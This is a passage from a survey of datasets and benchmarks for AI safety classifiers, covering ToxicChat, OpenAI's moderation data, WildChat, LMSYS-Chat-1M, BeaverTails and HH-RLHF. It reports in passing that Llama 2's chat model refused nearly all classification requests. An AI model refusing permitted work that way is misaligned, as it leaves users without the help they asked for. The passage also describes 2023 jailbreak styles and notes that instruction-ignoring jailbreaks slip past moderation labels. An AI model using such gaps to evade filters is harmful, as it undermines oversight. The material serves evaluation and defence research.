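Granite Guardian's F1 is far lower on ToxicChat than on AegisSafetyTest, the test split of the first Aegis dataset, but the model is slightly better at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones on ToxicChat. Most of the difference in F1 must therefore come from the rarity of harmful prompts in ToxicChat and from where the threshold is set. The Llama Guard results may have the same cause, or those models may rank ToxicChat's prompts badly.

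Hsu and colleagues' own model, Breeze Guard, did worse on ToxicChat by both measures, with an F1 of 0.49 and an AUROC of 0.84. They had trained it on about 12,000 mostly synthetic prompts about harms specific to Taiwan, such as scams that impersonate local shops. On their Taiwanese test, it scored 0.84 when it reasoned before answering, against 0.69 for Granite Guardian. ToxicChat also differs from the training data in language and types of harm, so its lower scores there can't be blamed on synthetic data alone.

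Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* (2026) is the broadest current comparison. The testing firm published it in partnership with NVIDIA and tested several of NVIDIA's guard models, though it describes its analysis as independent. The other models tested include Llama Guard 3 and 4, Qwen3Guard, WildGuard, Granite Guardian 4.1, Google's ShieldGemma and OpenAI's current moderation tool. Each classified 7,232 prompts: the whole test half of ToxicChat, 1,699 prompts from WildGuardMix's test set, and the 450 prompts of XSTest.

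The main result is the average of the three F1 scores, with each dataset weighted equally so that ToxicChat's size does not dominate. The scores are still not directly comparable, because F1 falls as the share of harmful prompts falls, and that share is about 7% in ToxicChat and 44% in XSTest. The firm also charts recall against the share of safe prompts allowed through for each dataset, and these charts are a better guide than the average. The firm concludes from them that no single model is best, because some catch more harmful prompts than others but also block more safe ones.

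The models received different instructions, and the differences matter for ToxicChat. Llama Guard and several others used their built-in policies. For models that expect the operator to supply a policy, Artificial Analysis wrote one, with wording that varies by model. Granite Guardian's policy lists "jailbreak attempts" among the things to block. The policy for gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model, omits them and classifies anything outside its list as safe. If both models follow their instructions, Granite Guardian should flag the Peebo prompt and gpt-oss-safeguard should pass it.

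The gpt-oss-safeguard policy also gives a steamy romance scene between consenting adults as an example of a safe request. ToxicChat's labellers worked from a definition written for social media and may well have labelled such a request toxic. A low score on ToxicChat can therefore mean that a model failed to understand a prompt, or that it correctly applied a policy different from the labellers'.

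### One website, two weeks

All of ToxicChat comes from one demo of Vicuna. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that traffic from ChatGPT or Bard would represent users better, but the companies did not make it available. People who tried Vicuna in the days after its release were probably more interested in new chatbots than the average user, and some came to see what it would refuse. The 7% toxic share among their prompts may not hold for a bank's help desk or a homework app.

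The dataset contains only the first message of each conversation, so it cannot test whether a classifier detects a harmful purpose that emerges over several turns. According to UC San Diego's *Working Towards Toxic-Free AI*, the team planned to extend the work to whole conversations. More than 99% of the prompts are in English, so a classifier could score well on ToxicChat even if it wrongly treated Chinese script as a sign of danger, as an early version of HaloGuard did.

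The test half also has only about 360 harmful prompts, so a measured recall of 80% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way. For the 90 or so jailbreak prompts, the margin is about 8 points, so one classifier's modest lead over another on jailbreaks may be luck.

The jailbreaks are from spring 2023, when a common method was to give the chatbot a new name and tell it that it had no rules. Developers have had years to train against such prompts, and the dataset has been public for most of that time. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports an overlap of at least 3.2% between ToxicChat and training data in its comparison. A guard model trained on some of the test prompts and their labels has an advantage on those prompts that it will not have with new users.

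## OpenAI's moderation set, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat: labels on live traffic

Companies with far more traffic than the Vicuna demo seldom publish any of it, but OpenAI has described how it labels its own. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains how the company built its moderation tool, which Lin and colleagues later found missed nearly nine in ten of ToxicChat's toxic prompts. The tool gives each text eight scores. Five are for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and three are for severe forms: sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and graphic violence.

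### Finding rare harms in ordinary traffic

The main difficulty was finding harmful examples to label. In a sample of user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats. At that rate, people would have to read almost six million prompts to find 1,000 hateful threats.

OpenAI's engineers therefore use the current version of the tool to choose which texts people label, which is called active learning. They draw a large random sample of production traffic, mask personal details and score every text. They then pick some texts at random, some with high scores, which are probably harmful, and some with scores near 0.5, where the tool's predictions are least certain. Annotators hired through outside companies label these texts, and the engineers retrain the tool on the enlarged dataset and repeat the process.

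To test active learning, Markov and colleagues trained two models, starting from the same 6,000 public examples. In each of three rounds, the latest model scored 500,000 production texts, and the researchers chose about 2,000 for labelling. Of the texts chosen at random, 3.4% were harmful, compared with about 40% of those chosen by active learning. The share of hateful threats rose from 0.03% to 0.67%, still only about 13 texts in 2,000.

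Active learning can miss harmful texts that the tool scores near zero. These texts can enter the dataset only through the random part of the selection, which will usually contain no examples of the rarest harms. OpenAI's own staff also attack each new version before release, which can expose some of these gaps.

### Checking the labels

Harmful texts are rare, so auditors would learn little from measuring their agreement with annotators on a random sample. For each category, they instead check ten texts that annotators labelled harmful, to find any that are harmless, and ten that the tool considers more likely harmful than not, to find any harmful ones that annotators missed. The engineers then calculate the annotators' F1, treating the auditors' labels as correct.

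They also look for mistakes in the existing training data. They split it in half, train a model on each half and use it to score the other. They flag the examples where a model disagrees with the label and audit a random portion of them. If more than 30% of the audited labels are wrong, annotators relabel all the flagged examples.

### Synthetic examples where real ones are rare

OpenAI's engineers had GPT-3 write examples where production traffic contained too few. In one prompt, they requested a forum post about self-harm from the point of view of a teenage friend, containing the word "camera". Varying these details kept the texts from all sounding alike. People then labelled the texts.

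When the team skipped this last step and labelled each synthetic text according to the instruction that had produced it, the extra data made the model worse. The synthetic set was twice the size of the labelled one. Sets like WildJailbreak may have the same problem because their labels also come from instructions, though GPT-3 followed instructions less reliably than later models and WildJailbreak was at least filtered.

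Synthetic text worked better for correcting a specific error. Early versions of the tool rated the phrase "black women" as hateful. The engineers wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled them with either a group of people, which makes the sentence hateful, or an object such as a black blanket, which makes it harmless.

Markov and colleagues trained models on three datasets and tested them on a sample of production traffic. The first dataset had about 90,000 public texts, the second added 69,000 synthetic texts, and the third also added 60,000 labelled production texts. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing scores roughly the share of harmful examples, which is close to zero here for most categories.

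| | Public | Public and synthetic | With production texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Hate | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Violence | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Self-harm | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| Graphic violence | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.44 |

The production texts helped much more than the synthetic ones, although there were fewer of them. Coming from the same traffic as the test data gave them an advantage, but the tool has to handle that traffic in use too. Much of the synthetic data targeted hate, where it helped most.

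Unlabelled traffic can partly make up for missing labels. In a further experiment, a second network learned to distinguish public from production texts by the classifier's internal representations, while the classifier learned to make those representations similar. With only public labels, this raised the self-harm score from 0.06 to 0.28. When the training data also included labelled production texts, the score rose by only 0.01.

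### The 1,680 released texts

The 1,680 test items OpenAI released come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and from language models. None come from its production traffic, which OpenAI kept private for legal and privacy reasons. Researchers often use the set alongside ToxicChat, and *ExpGuard* (2026) describes its items as prompts, but they are not a sample of what people write to chatbots.

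The labels follow OpenAI's eight categories, which don't cover fraud or false information, two of the harms on WildJailbreak's list. According to the notes published with the data, OpenAI's *Evaluation dataset for the paper "A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection"* (2022), if an item has no label for a category, that label is unknown. Most later tests need a single verdict of safe or unsafe. Treating every missing label as "no" may mark some unsafe texts as safe, while dropping the incomplete items leaves a smaller test that isn't comparable with other people's.

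A classifier's score also depends on how closely its categories match the dataset's labels. On OpenAI's set, OpenAI's tool scored 0.80 for hate and Perspective scored 0.69. On the "toxic" label in comments from Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, Perspective scored 0.98 and OpenAI's tool scored 0.93. Markov and colleagues expected this, since each tool did best on labels close to its own definitions.

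### Working from a written policy

OpenAI still uses the set as one of its tests, including for the moderation model of September 2024, according to OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers*, and for gpt-oss-safeguard a year later. The two gpt-oss-safeguard models, with about 120 and 20 billion parameters, take a policy supplied by the operator and reason about whether a text breaks it, so the operator can change the rules without collecting new labels. The F1 scores below, in per cent, are from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025).

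| | ToxicChat | 2022 set |
|---|---|---|
| Larger gpt-oss-safeguard | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| Smaller gpt-oss-safeguard | 79.9 | 82.9 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 81.0 | 79.8 |
| Safety Reasoner (internal to OpenAI) | 81.3 | 82.8 |
| Larger gpt-oss | 76.7 | 80.4 |
| Smaller gpt-oss | 75.9 | 78.7 |

The last two rows are the general models from which OpenAI made the safeguard versions, so the extra training added between 2.5 and 4.2 points. For the 2022 set, OpenAI gave the models its internal policies, one of which was adapted to allow for later changes. The models therefore followed much the same rules as the original labels, which an outside guard model would not have done. For ToxicChat, OpenAI wrote a short policy by hand.

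Scores were much lower on a harder internal test, which gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the human-approved label for every policy. The larger safeguard model was correct on 46.3% of texts and GPT-5 on 43.2%. Small error rates add up under this measure. For example, a model that is right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent mistakes, would get all five right only 47% of the time.

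Labelled data is still needed alongside written policies. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and it recommends considering such a classifier for complex risks. Reasoning about every message is slow and expensive, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to decide which messages its own reasoning model should examine.

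### Real conversations with automatic labels

Researchers outside the large companies have real traffic, but few have tens of thousands of human safety labels on it. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains one million conversations that people held with 25 models between April and August 2023. The conversations come from the Vicuna demo, which also supplied ToxicChat, and from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two models' answers. *WildChat* collected another million by offering free access to ChatGPT, and its later releases are several times larger.

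No person assigned the safety labels in either collection. Both sets of researchers ran OpenAI's moderation tool over the messages, and WildChat's also used Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *ShareChat*, compare the shares that OpenAI's tool flagged in these collections and in their own, which consists of conversations that users had shared publicly:

| | User messages | Chatbot messages |
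|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 3.08% | 4.12% |
| WildChat | 6.05% | 5.18% |
| ShareChat | 2.9% | 3.2% |

Counting whole conversations gives higher figures, because one flagged message is enough. By that measure, 54,427 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, or 5.4%, contain something unsafe.

Most of the flagged material is sexual. In WildChat, 88.51% of toxic user turns contain sexual content. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, 33,968 of the flagged conversations have a sexual label and only 863 have a self-harm label. A classifier can therefore have high recall on WildChat while missing most of the other harmful messages. If it caught 95% of the sexual messages and 20% of the rest, its overall recall would be 86%.

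### How the labeller's misses carry over

Zheng and colleagues warn that the moderation tool's recall may be low, so the dataset probably contains more harmful content than the tool flagged. When they read through conversations, they found many harmful ones that it had missed. In one, the user asked for a story involving rape. In another, the user hid a racist request in a few lines of code.

They built a small test from such cases, using 110 toxic messages that version 005 of the tool had missed, which they labelled by hand, and 25 harmless messages. Version 006 scored an F1 of 0.36, GPT-4 scored 0.71, and Llama 2's chat model scored zero because it refused nearly all of the classification requests. The results show that version 006 still struggled with the kind of message version 005 had missed. Because the researchers selected the toxic messages from those misses, the scores do not measure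 the tool's recall on ordinary traffic.

The effect of missed labels on training depends on whether the misses are random. Let h(x) be the chance that a text like x is harmful and r(x) the labeller's recall on such texts. If the labeller raises no false alarms, then

P(labelled harmful | x) = r(x) · h(x)

and a classifier trained on these labels learns to predict this product instead of h(x). If r is 0.4 for every kind of text, all scores shrink in proportion but the ranking stays the same, and a lower threshold repairs the damage. But suppose that r is 0.9 for crude messages and 0.05 for polite ones. A polite message that is certainly harmful then gets a score of 0.05, below the 0.09 of a crude message with only a 10% chance of being harmful. More data with the same labels would only teach the classifier this error more precisely.

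The moderation tool misses messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M because it has no category for them. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched the dataset's English conversations for phrases that insult, threaten or try to coerce the chatbot. They found that the tool cannot detect jailbreaks that merely tell the chatbot to ignore its instructions, because the wording isn't toxic. A classifier trained on the tool's labels therefore learns to treat these jailbreaks as safe.

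The labeller's misses do even more harm in a test. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are harmful and the labeller found only 40 of them. A perfect classifier flags all 100, but 60 of its flags count as false alarms, so its F1 is 0.57, while a classifier that exactly copies the labeller scores 1.

Some researchers use the labels to select prompts, which has a similar effect. *BingoGuard* (2025), which presents a guard model that also rates the severity of harm, took 10,000 WildChat queries from those that OpenAI's tool had flagged, so this part of its data contains no queries that the tool missed. *WildJailbreak* also looked for disguised requests only in flagged conversations, and so would have missed any disguise that got past the filter.

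A classifier can still improve on its labeller if it has other sources of knowledge. Zheng and colleagues trained a version of Vicuna on the 1,000 top flagged messages in each of five categories and 1,000 ordinary messages, with explanations written by GPT-4. Training raised its F1 on the test of missed messages from 0.35 to 0.65. The top flagged messages are unlikely to be mislabelled, and a random sample of ordinary messages contains few missed harms. The base model and GPT-4's explanations presumably supplied knowledge that the labels lacked.

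### Newer collections

New datasets of real conversations with safety labels are still appearing, but most of the labels come from models. ShareChat has 142,808 conversations with ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, dating from April 2023 to October 2025. *sharetrawl*, a 2026 collection that includes ShareChat, had reached 244,484 conversations by September, more than 100,000 of them from 2026.

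For *sharetrawl*, a cheap model reads each conversation and passes suspicious ones to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores them from 0 to 100. Conversations that score at least 50 count as harmful, 6.15% in all. To check the first step, the maintainers had Opus read 2,000 conversations that the first model had rejected, and Opus flagged one. This suggests that the first step misses about 76 harmful conversations, compared with the 14,998 flagged. The check does not measure what Opus misses, and the maintainers state that the labels are model judgements and not the truth.

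About 84% of the flagged conversations in *sharetrawl* are labelled "misinformation" and 13% "sexual", whereas most of those in WildChat are labelled "sexual". The two datasets have different users and platforms, but they were also labelled with different tools, and OpenAI's moderation tool, used for WildChat, has no category for misinformation. The choice of classifier also affects how much harm there appears to be. On the same two million messages from *sharetrawl*, Detoxify flagged 1.69% and a small version of Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.80%, each at the threshold the maintainers chose.

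*RealHarm* (2025) instead collects known failures of chatbots in real use. OpenAI's tool raised no false alarms but caught only 8 of the dataset's 68 unsafe cases. GPT-4o caught 61 when given the dataset's own policy. That policy includes replies that lose track of the conversation, which OpenAI's tool is not designed to detect, and this partly explains the tool's low recall.

### Who the users are and what they agreed to

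According to Zheng and colleagues, most visitors to their site were hobbyists and researchers trying out new models. As in ToxicChat, many pasted in the same jailbreaks. Zeng and colleagues found 6,403 messages that matched their jailbreak patterns, of which only 2,199 were distinct.

The users also differed from model to model. The share of conversations in which the moderation tool flagged a user's message for harassment or hate ranged from 0.54% for an early Claude model to 7.21% for a small open model, FastChat-T5. Most of this spread was present in users' first messages, before the model replied. So an operator can't assume that the rate of harmful messages on one chatbot will hold for another, even on the same website.

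Yan and colleagues suggest that people behave better than usual when they know they are being recorded. Yet WildChat, whose users explicitly agreed to be recorded, has the highest flagged share of the three collections. The comparison cannot separate the effect of recording from other possible effects. Free access may have attracted people to WildChat who wanted explicit stories, and people who publish conversations through shareable links may leave out embarrassing ones.

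The form of consent varies. WildChat's users opted in to data collection, whereas visitors to the LMSYS site consented by accepting its terms of use. The people in ShareChat made their conversations public but did not agree to take part in research. Yan and colleagues obtained approval from an ethics board and automatically removed names, phone numbers and similar details. The maintainers of *sharetrawl* approve each access request by hand, and they delete a conversation from current and earlier versions if someone in it asks. OpenAI says it obtains consent from the customers whose data it uses to train its moderation models, but its agreement with them does not cover publication.

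### How prompts change

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compared groups of WildChat's English prompts from April 2023 to May 2024 using MAUVE, a measure that is close to 1 for similar collections of text and close to 0 for very different ones. Random samples scored 0.96 against each other. Prompts from different periods averaged 0.54, those from different groups of users 0.61, and those from different places 0.05.

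They then trained language models on conversations from one period, group or place and tested them on prompts from another. They compared each model with one whose training data included the period, group or place of the test prompts, using GPT-4o to judge which answer was better. Models trained on older conversations lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%. Models trained on conversations from other users or places lost 88% and won at most 2%. The paper's "73% average loss" is the average share of comparisons lost, not a 73% fall in quality.

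The result for user groups is puzzling because prompts differed less between groups than between periods, yet the losses were twice as high. Heavy users often sent the same template with small changes, so the opposing model may have seen near-copies of the test prompts in training.

Seegmiller and Preum measured answer quality, and a safety classifier may be affected more or less than a chatbot. In the small sample they read, later prompts tended to be longer and contain more formatting instructions, while earlier ones were more casual. A classifier trained on conversations from 2023 would have had few examples of prompts like the later ones. OpenAI's labelling loop can pick up such changes because it draws on new traffic in every round, whereas LMSYS-Chat-1M ends in August 2023.

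## BeaverTails: crowdworker labels on questions and answers

Unlike WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, BeaverTails has human labels throughout, but its questions come from red-teaming and its answers from a weak chatbot. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team at Peking University built the dataset to make chatbots safer and to train classifiers. All of its safety labels are response labels.

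### Where the text came from

Ji and colleagues started with over 28,000 red-team questions from two collections. The first comes from Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), for which 324 crowdworkers in the United States were hired to "make the AI behave badly" in conversation. The researchers suggested some topics and asked the workers to avoid obvious profanity, but otherwise let them decide what to write. The second collection, Safety-Prompts, comes from *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models* (2023), which used language models to expand a set of collected prompts. Language models may therefore have written some of BeaverTails' questions, although later papers often describe them all as human-written. Ji and colleagues do not say how many questions came from each collection.

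BeaverTails kept only the opening question of each conversation and added context where the question was too short to make sense. The questions average 14 words.

Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model from Stanford, wrote several answers to each question. To vary the answers in the first release, the team set the model's temperature to 1.5, which makes word choice unusually random. These answers average 61 words.

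### Labels and examples

There are two releases:

| | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 7,774 | 16,851 |
| Question-answer pairs | 30,207 | 99,734 |
| Safety labels | 30,207 | 333,963 |
| Labels per pair | 1 | 3.34 |
| Share of labels that are "unsafe" | 57.32% | 55.36% |

The larger release contains 333,963 labels, a figure often misreported as the number of question-answer pairs. Several crowdworkers judged each pair, so a pair with three labels is counted three times. A classifier trained on the whole release therefore sees fewer than 100,000 distinct texts. The size of the test data is also reported by counting labels. *Granite Guardian* (2024) and *FanarGuard* (2025), which both present guard models, describe 33,400 labelled pairs, a tenth of the number of labels.

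### The rule for a safe pair

Crowdworkers judged each question-answer pair against 14 categories: hate speech; discrimination; violence; financial and property crime; privacy violation; drugs and weapons; non-violent unethical behaviour; sexual content; controversial topics; misinformation about ethics, law and safety; terrorism and organised crime; self-harm; animal abuse; and child abuse. A pair is safe only if it is "risk-neutral" in every category, meaning it neither causes nor encourages that kind of harm.

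One question in the paper is how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. Alpaca's answer recommends planning ahead and distracting the staff. An annotator following the guidelines would mark it under property crime, and probably also under violence, a category that covers aiding and abetting and lists "teaching criminal methods" among its examples. Either mark makes the question-answer pair unsafe. A second model, which the team trained to be safer, replies that stealing is illegal and can have serious consequences. That answer gives no help and discourages the theft, so no category applies and the pair is safe. A label based only on the prompt would be "harmful" for both pairs.

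A safe answer need not be a refusal, and an answer can be unsafe without giving any instructions. If the question expresses a prejudice, the guidelines require the answer to rebut, oppose or discourage it, so a plain "I agree!" is unsafe. A harmless question can also be part of an unsafe pair. In one example from the guidelines, someone asks whether drink-driving is illegal and is told that it is, but to drive slowly when doing it.

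Some categories are much broader than those of a typical guard model. The guidelines class strong opinions on political subjects as unsafe, and the notes on violence include encouraging users to join demonstrations. But falsehoods count as unsafe only if they bear on safety, law or morality. For example, the guidelines class a badly wrong answer about what happened on 6 January 2021 as safe.

Because a pair counts as safe only if none of the 14 categories is marked, labelling mistakes are also more likely to produce false "unsafe" labels. If an annotator wrongly marked each category 1% of the time, independently of the others, 13% of harmless pairs would be labelled unsafe.

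### Training the crowdworkers

A Chinese data-labelling company supplied about 70 full-time annotators, chosen from about 200. All had passed a college English test, and each had to match the researchers' answers on at least 90% of a trial set.

The researchers rejected every batch in the first two weeks. Annotators were judging safety and ranking the answers in a single step, and they disagreed with the researchers about what makes an answer to a harmful question harmless. The disputes were mostly about whether an incorrect answer counts as harmful and how a chatbot should handle subjects like gun control. The researchers then split the work into two steps. Annotators first checked each question and answer against the 14 harm categories, then ranked the answers to each question, which produced a separate set of preference comparisons.

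The change raised agreement with the researchers by about 15%. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. The researchers checked at least a tenth of each batch and accepted it only if they agreed with 90% of the labels. This makes the labels more consistent, but it also means they reflect the views of one research team. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators who applied those views had similar cultural backgrounds.

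### How far the crowdworkers agreed

In the larger release, crowdworkers agreed with each other on 81.68% of the safe-or-unsafe labels. If this is the average over pairs of annotators, and each annotator marked about 55.36% of examples unsafe, then

pₑ = 0.5536² + 0.4464² = 0.506

κ = (0.8168 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506) = 0.63

That is not far below the 0.71 that the same calculation gave for ToxicChat, even though BeaverTails has much lower raw agreement. Under the same assumptions, one BeaverTails annotator would have an F1 of 0.83 when scored against another's labels as ground truth.

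Anthropic's data may offer a more useful comparison. When Ganguli and colleagues asked reviewers how far a red-teamer had succeeded in making the chatbot "say something bad", kappa was between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on the scale and whether the red-teamer's own rating was included. Their reviewers read whole conversations with different chatbots, so the gap in agreement has several possible causes. But it fits the Peking team's experience that people agree more when answering several specific questions than one vague one.

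This disagreement limits the accuracy a classifier can reach. Suppose that every question-answer pair has exactly three labels. When one annotator dissents, two of the three pairings of annotators disagree, so an overall disagreement of 18.32% means that 27% of question-answer pairs have a dissenter. A classifier gives the same output for the same text, so it must get at least one of the three labels wrong on each of those pairs. Its accuracy on the individual labels therefore cannot exceed about 91%. Using the majority label for each pair would remove this limit, but the smaller release has only one label per pair.

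### The moderation test of 2023

The team trained a classifier on the smaller release and tested it on answers from Vicuna, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Alpaca. Each of the four chatbots answered 140 red-team prompts, ten per category. GPT-4, given the list of categories, agreed with the human annotators more often than the trained classifier did. The annotators, GPT-4 and the classifier all rated the Alpaca models much less safe than the other two, and they disagreed most about the Alpaca models' answers.

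Two existing tools did badly. Perspective reacted to keywords, so it gave low scores to Alpaca's answers about terrorism or animal abuse that all three judges considered harmful, and it flagged harmless answers to sexually explicit questions. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of Alpaca's answers to the ten prompts in each of three categories (terrorism, privacy, and drugs and weapons), although the three judges unanimously flagged at least half of them. In the sexual category, it flagged one of GPT-3.5's ten answers and two of Vicuna's ten, all of which the judges considered safe.

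These results are now mainly of historical interest. The comparison was also uneven, because OpenAI's tool had no categories for terrorism, privacy or drugs, and the trained classifier was trained on labels from the same annotation team that supplied the human verdicts.

Later classifiers have the same mismatch of categories. *FanarGuard* reports an F1 of 0.73 on BeaverTails for Llama Guard 2 and 0.70 for Llama Guard 3. Flagging every pair would score between 0.71 and 0.73, because more than half of the pairs are unsafe. The two models are surely better than that in practice, since a model can have high precision and still score 0.70 if it doesn't flag the political opinions and petty dishonesty that BeaverTails counts as harm. They scored 0.88 and 0.89 on SafeRLHF, a related dataset that reuses BeaverTails questions, so the questions alone cannot explain the low scores.

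### Using the labels for prompts alone

BeaverTails has no prompt labels, but researchers sometimes use its pair labels as prompt labels. *CHASE* (2026), which trains one model to attack another, selected pairs from the smaller release "where the prompt was flagged as unsafe". Many of these prompts were statements or opinions, not requests, and the researchers filtered them out. Such a statement can easily end up in an unsafe pair, since Alpaca only had to agree with it.

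The reverse problem occurs when a harmful question has a safe answer. If the grocery-store question appears once with each of its two answers, transferring the labels to the question marks it as both harmful and harmless. *CourtGuard*, which judges texts against a written policy, disputes some BeaverTails labels largely for this reason.

How much does the transfer cost? Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HoloAegis*, measured it with a classifier that needs very little fitting. An unmodified text encoder turns each text into a list of numbers. The researchers group the safe and the unsafe training texts into up to 300 clusters each, and a new text scores as unsafe if it lies closer to the unsafe clusters. They sorted 13 of the 14 categories into four groups, left out controversial topics, and compared the AUROC on questions with the AUROC on answers:

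| | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and harm | 0.895 | 0.921 |
| Hate and harassment | 0.885 | 0.890 |
| Sexual content | 0.960 | 0.951 |
| Illegal acts | 0.798 | 0.834 |
| Mean | 0.885 | 0.899 |

The average gap is only about 0.015. It is largest for illegal acts, where the harm often comes from details in the answer. For sexual content, the wording of the question usually reveals the subject. The differences for hate and sexual content could be due to chance, but the other two are outside the margins of error for the questions.

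The method scored only 0.77 on the whole dataset, with all harms combined. Li and colleagues attribute this to the variety of harms rather than to the transferred labels, which seems right given how small the gaps are.

The small gap does not show that the labels work nearly as well for prompts as for pairs. Kadadekar (2026) gives a possible explanation for the gap in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*. On the smaller release, simple classifiers that received only the question had an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.73. When Kadadekar kept only questions with at least one safe and one unsafe answer, which left 11,597 of 30,120 pairs, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.55, barely better than guessing.

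For the other 62% of pairs, every answer to the question has the same label. Alpaca usually complied with harmful questions, so the question alone was enough to predict the label. If every question had three answers, as three-quarters of them do, a classifier that never saw an answer could in principle match 87% of the labels, by matching all of those on the uniform questions and two in three on the mixed ones. A good score on BeaverTails is therefore weak evidence that a classifier uses the content of the answers. Kadadekar recommends always reporting the score from the prompt alone for comparison.

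The mixed questions are hard even for classifiers that read the answers. A linear classifier trained on them scored between 0.63 and 0.70. One reason may be that the text encoders were not designed for safety, but the labels may also contribute. Only one crowdworker labelled each pair, so two equally harmful answers can get different labels because different people judged them.

Akrout, Kotevska and Wilson (2026), in *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics*, found a wider gap than Li and colleagues did. Their classifier uses two models, one fitted to safe texts and one to unsafe texts, to predict each token's embedding from the previous one, and chooses the class whose model predicts better. With the best of three encoders, it had an F1 of 0.73 on questions and 0.80 on answers. Accuracy is a fairer measure here, because flagging everything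 also gives an F1 of up to 0.73. The classifier was 71% accurate on questions and 78% on answers, compared with about 56% for labelling everything unsafe. Adding the question to the answer changed neither F1 nor accuracy.

### Questions shared between training and test

Each question in the larger release has about six distinct answers, so a random split of the pairs will put answers to the same question in both the training and test sets. Even with only three answers per question and 90% of the pairs in training, there is a 99% chance that a test pair's question also appears in the training data. The classifier can then label an answer to a question about grocery stores unsafe because another answer to that question was labelled unsafe in training, and for most questions in the smaller release this would give the right label.

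Splitting the data by question fixes this. Kadadekar did so after ignoring differences in capital letters and spacing, so that no question appeared in both parts. Also dropping the questions whose answers all have the same label forces a model to attend to the answers, but it discards most of the data. Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026) dropped these questions in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* to get matched pairs of answers for teaching a model to correct harmful ones, but the same selection suits a classifier.

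Splitting the data by question still leaves near-copies in both the training and test sets. Ganguli and colleagues found that some of their crowdworkers, who were paid per task, reused templates such as asking for an insulting term for some group that starts with a given letter. Two questions from the same template count as different, but a classifier learns the same thing from them. Other datasets also draw on Anthropic's red-team conversations. Llama Guard's training prompts came from them, so it may have been trained on some of the BeaverTails questions later used to test it.

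### Old answers and provoked questions

Current chatbots refuse most plainly harmful requests, but Alpaca rarely did. Among the mixed questions in Kadadekar's test data, only 5.1% of safe answers and 0.6% of unsafe ones opened with a standard refusal. Polite refusals of harmful questions illustrate the labelling rule well, but they are uncommon, at least in that part of the data. BeaverTails therefore gives a classifier few examples of refusals to train on. It also has few examples of the long answers newer models write, in which a few dangerous lines may sit among pages of warnings and harmless background.

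The questions also poorly represent what ordinary users ask. About 80% of Anthropic's red-team conversations came from roughly 50 people who were trying to provoke the chatbot, and their interests shaped the mix of harms. Li and colleagues count about 79,500 labels for violence in BeaverTails and 60,000 for non-violent unethical behaviour, but 6,900 for sexual content, 2,000 for self-harm and 1,700 for child abuse. A classifier could miss every sexual answer in BeaverTails and lose only about four percentage points of recall, yet most of the flagged messages in WildChat are sexual.

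Some harms may barely appear in the data. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attempts to obtain malicious code, although their models had learned some Python. None of BeaverTails' 14 categories is devoted to malicious code.

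## PKU-SafeRLHF: labels from comparing two answers

The crowdworkers who labelled BeaverTails also ranked the answers to each question. Developers use such rankings to train one model to score answers, then train a chatbot to write answers that score well. Each ranking can be split into preference comparisons between two answers. Two unsafe answers get the same safety label, but a person can usually say which is worse.

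### Anthropic's helpful and harmless data

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with Anthropic's models. At every turn, the worker received two answers and chose one. Some workers asked for help with ordinary writing tasks and questions, and chose the more helpful and honest answer. Others red-teamed the models and chose the more harmful answer. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

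The two tasks were separate, but the published dataset, HH-RLHF, combines them. Each pair has a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer. "Chosen" means more helpful in one part of the data and less harmful in the other. These qualities often conflict. For example, the most helpful answer to someone planning a bank robbery is a good plan, which is also harmful. Bai and colleagues found that scoring models trained mainly on one part did much worse than chance on the other.

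A choice in the red-teaming part can also mix the two qualities. The comparison does not show whether an answer was less harmful because the model declined to help or because it misunderstood the question and wrote nonsense.

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. They read 4,200 of the roughly 42,000 conversations that end in a "chosen" answer from the red-teaming part, and sorted them into three groups:

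| Chosen answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: refuses, or explains why the subject is harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful: nonsense, repetition or misunderstanding | 44.5% |
| Harmful: complies, or expresses harmful opinions | 43.7% |

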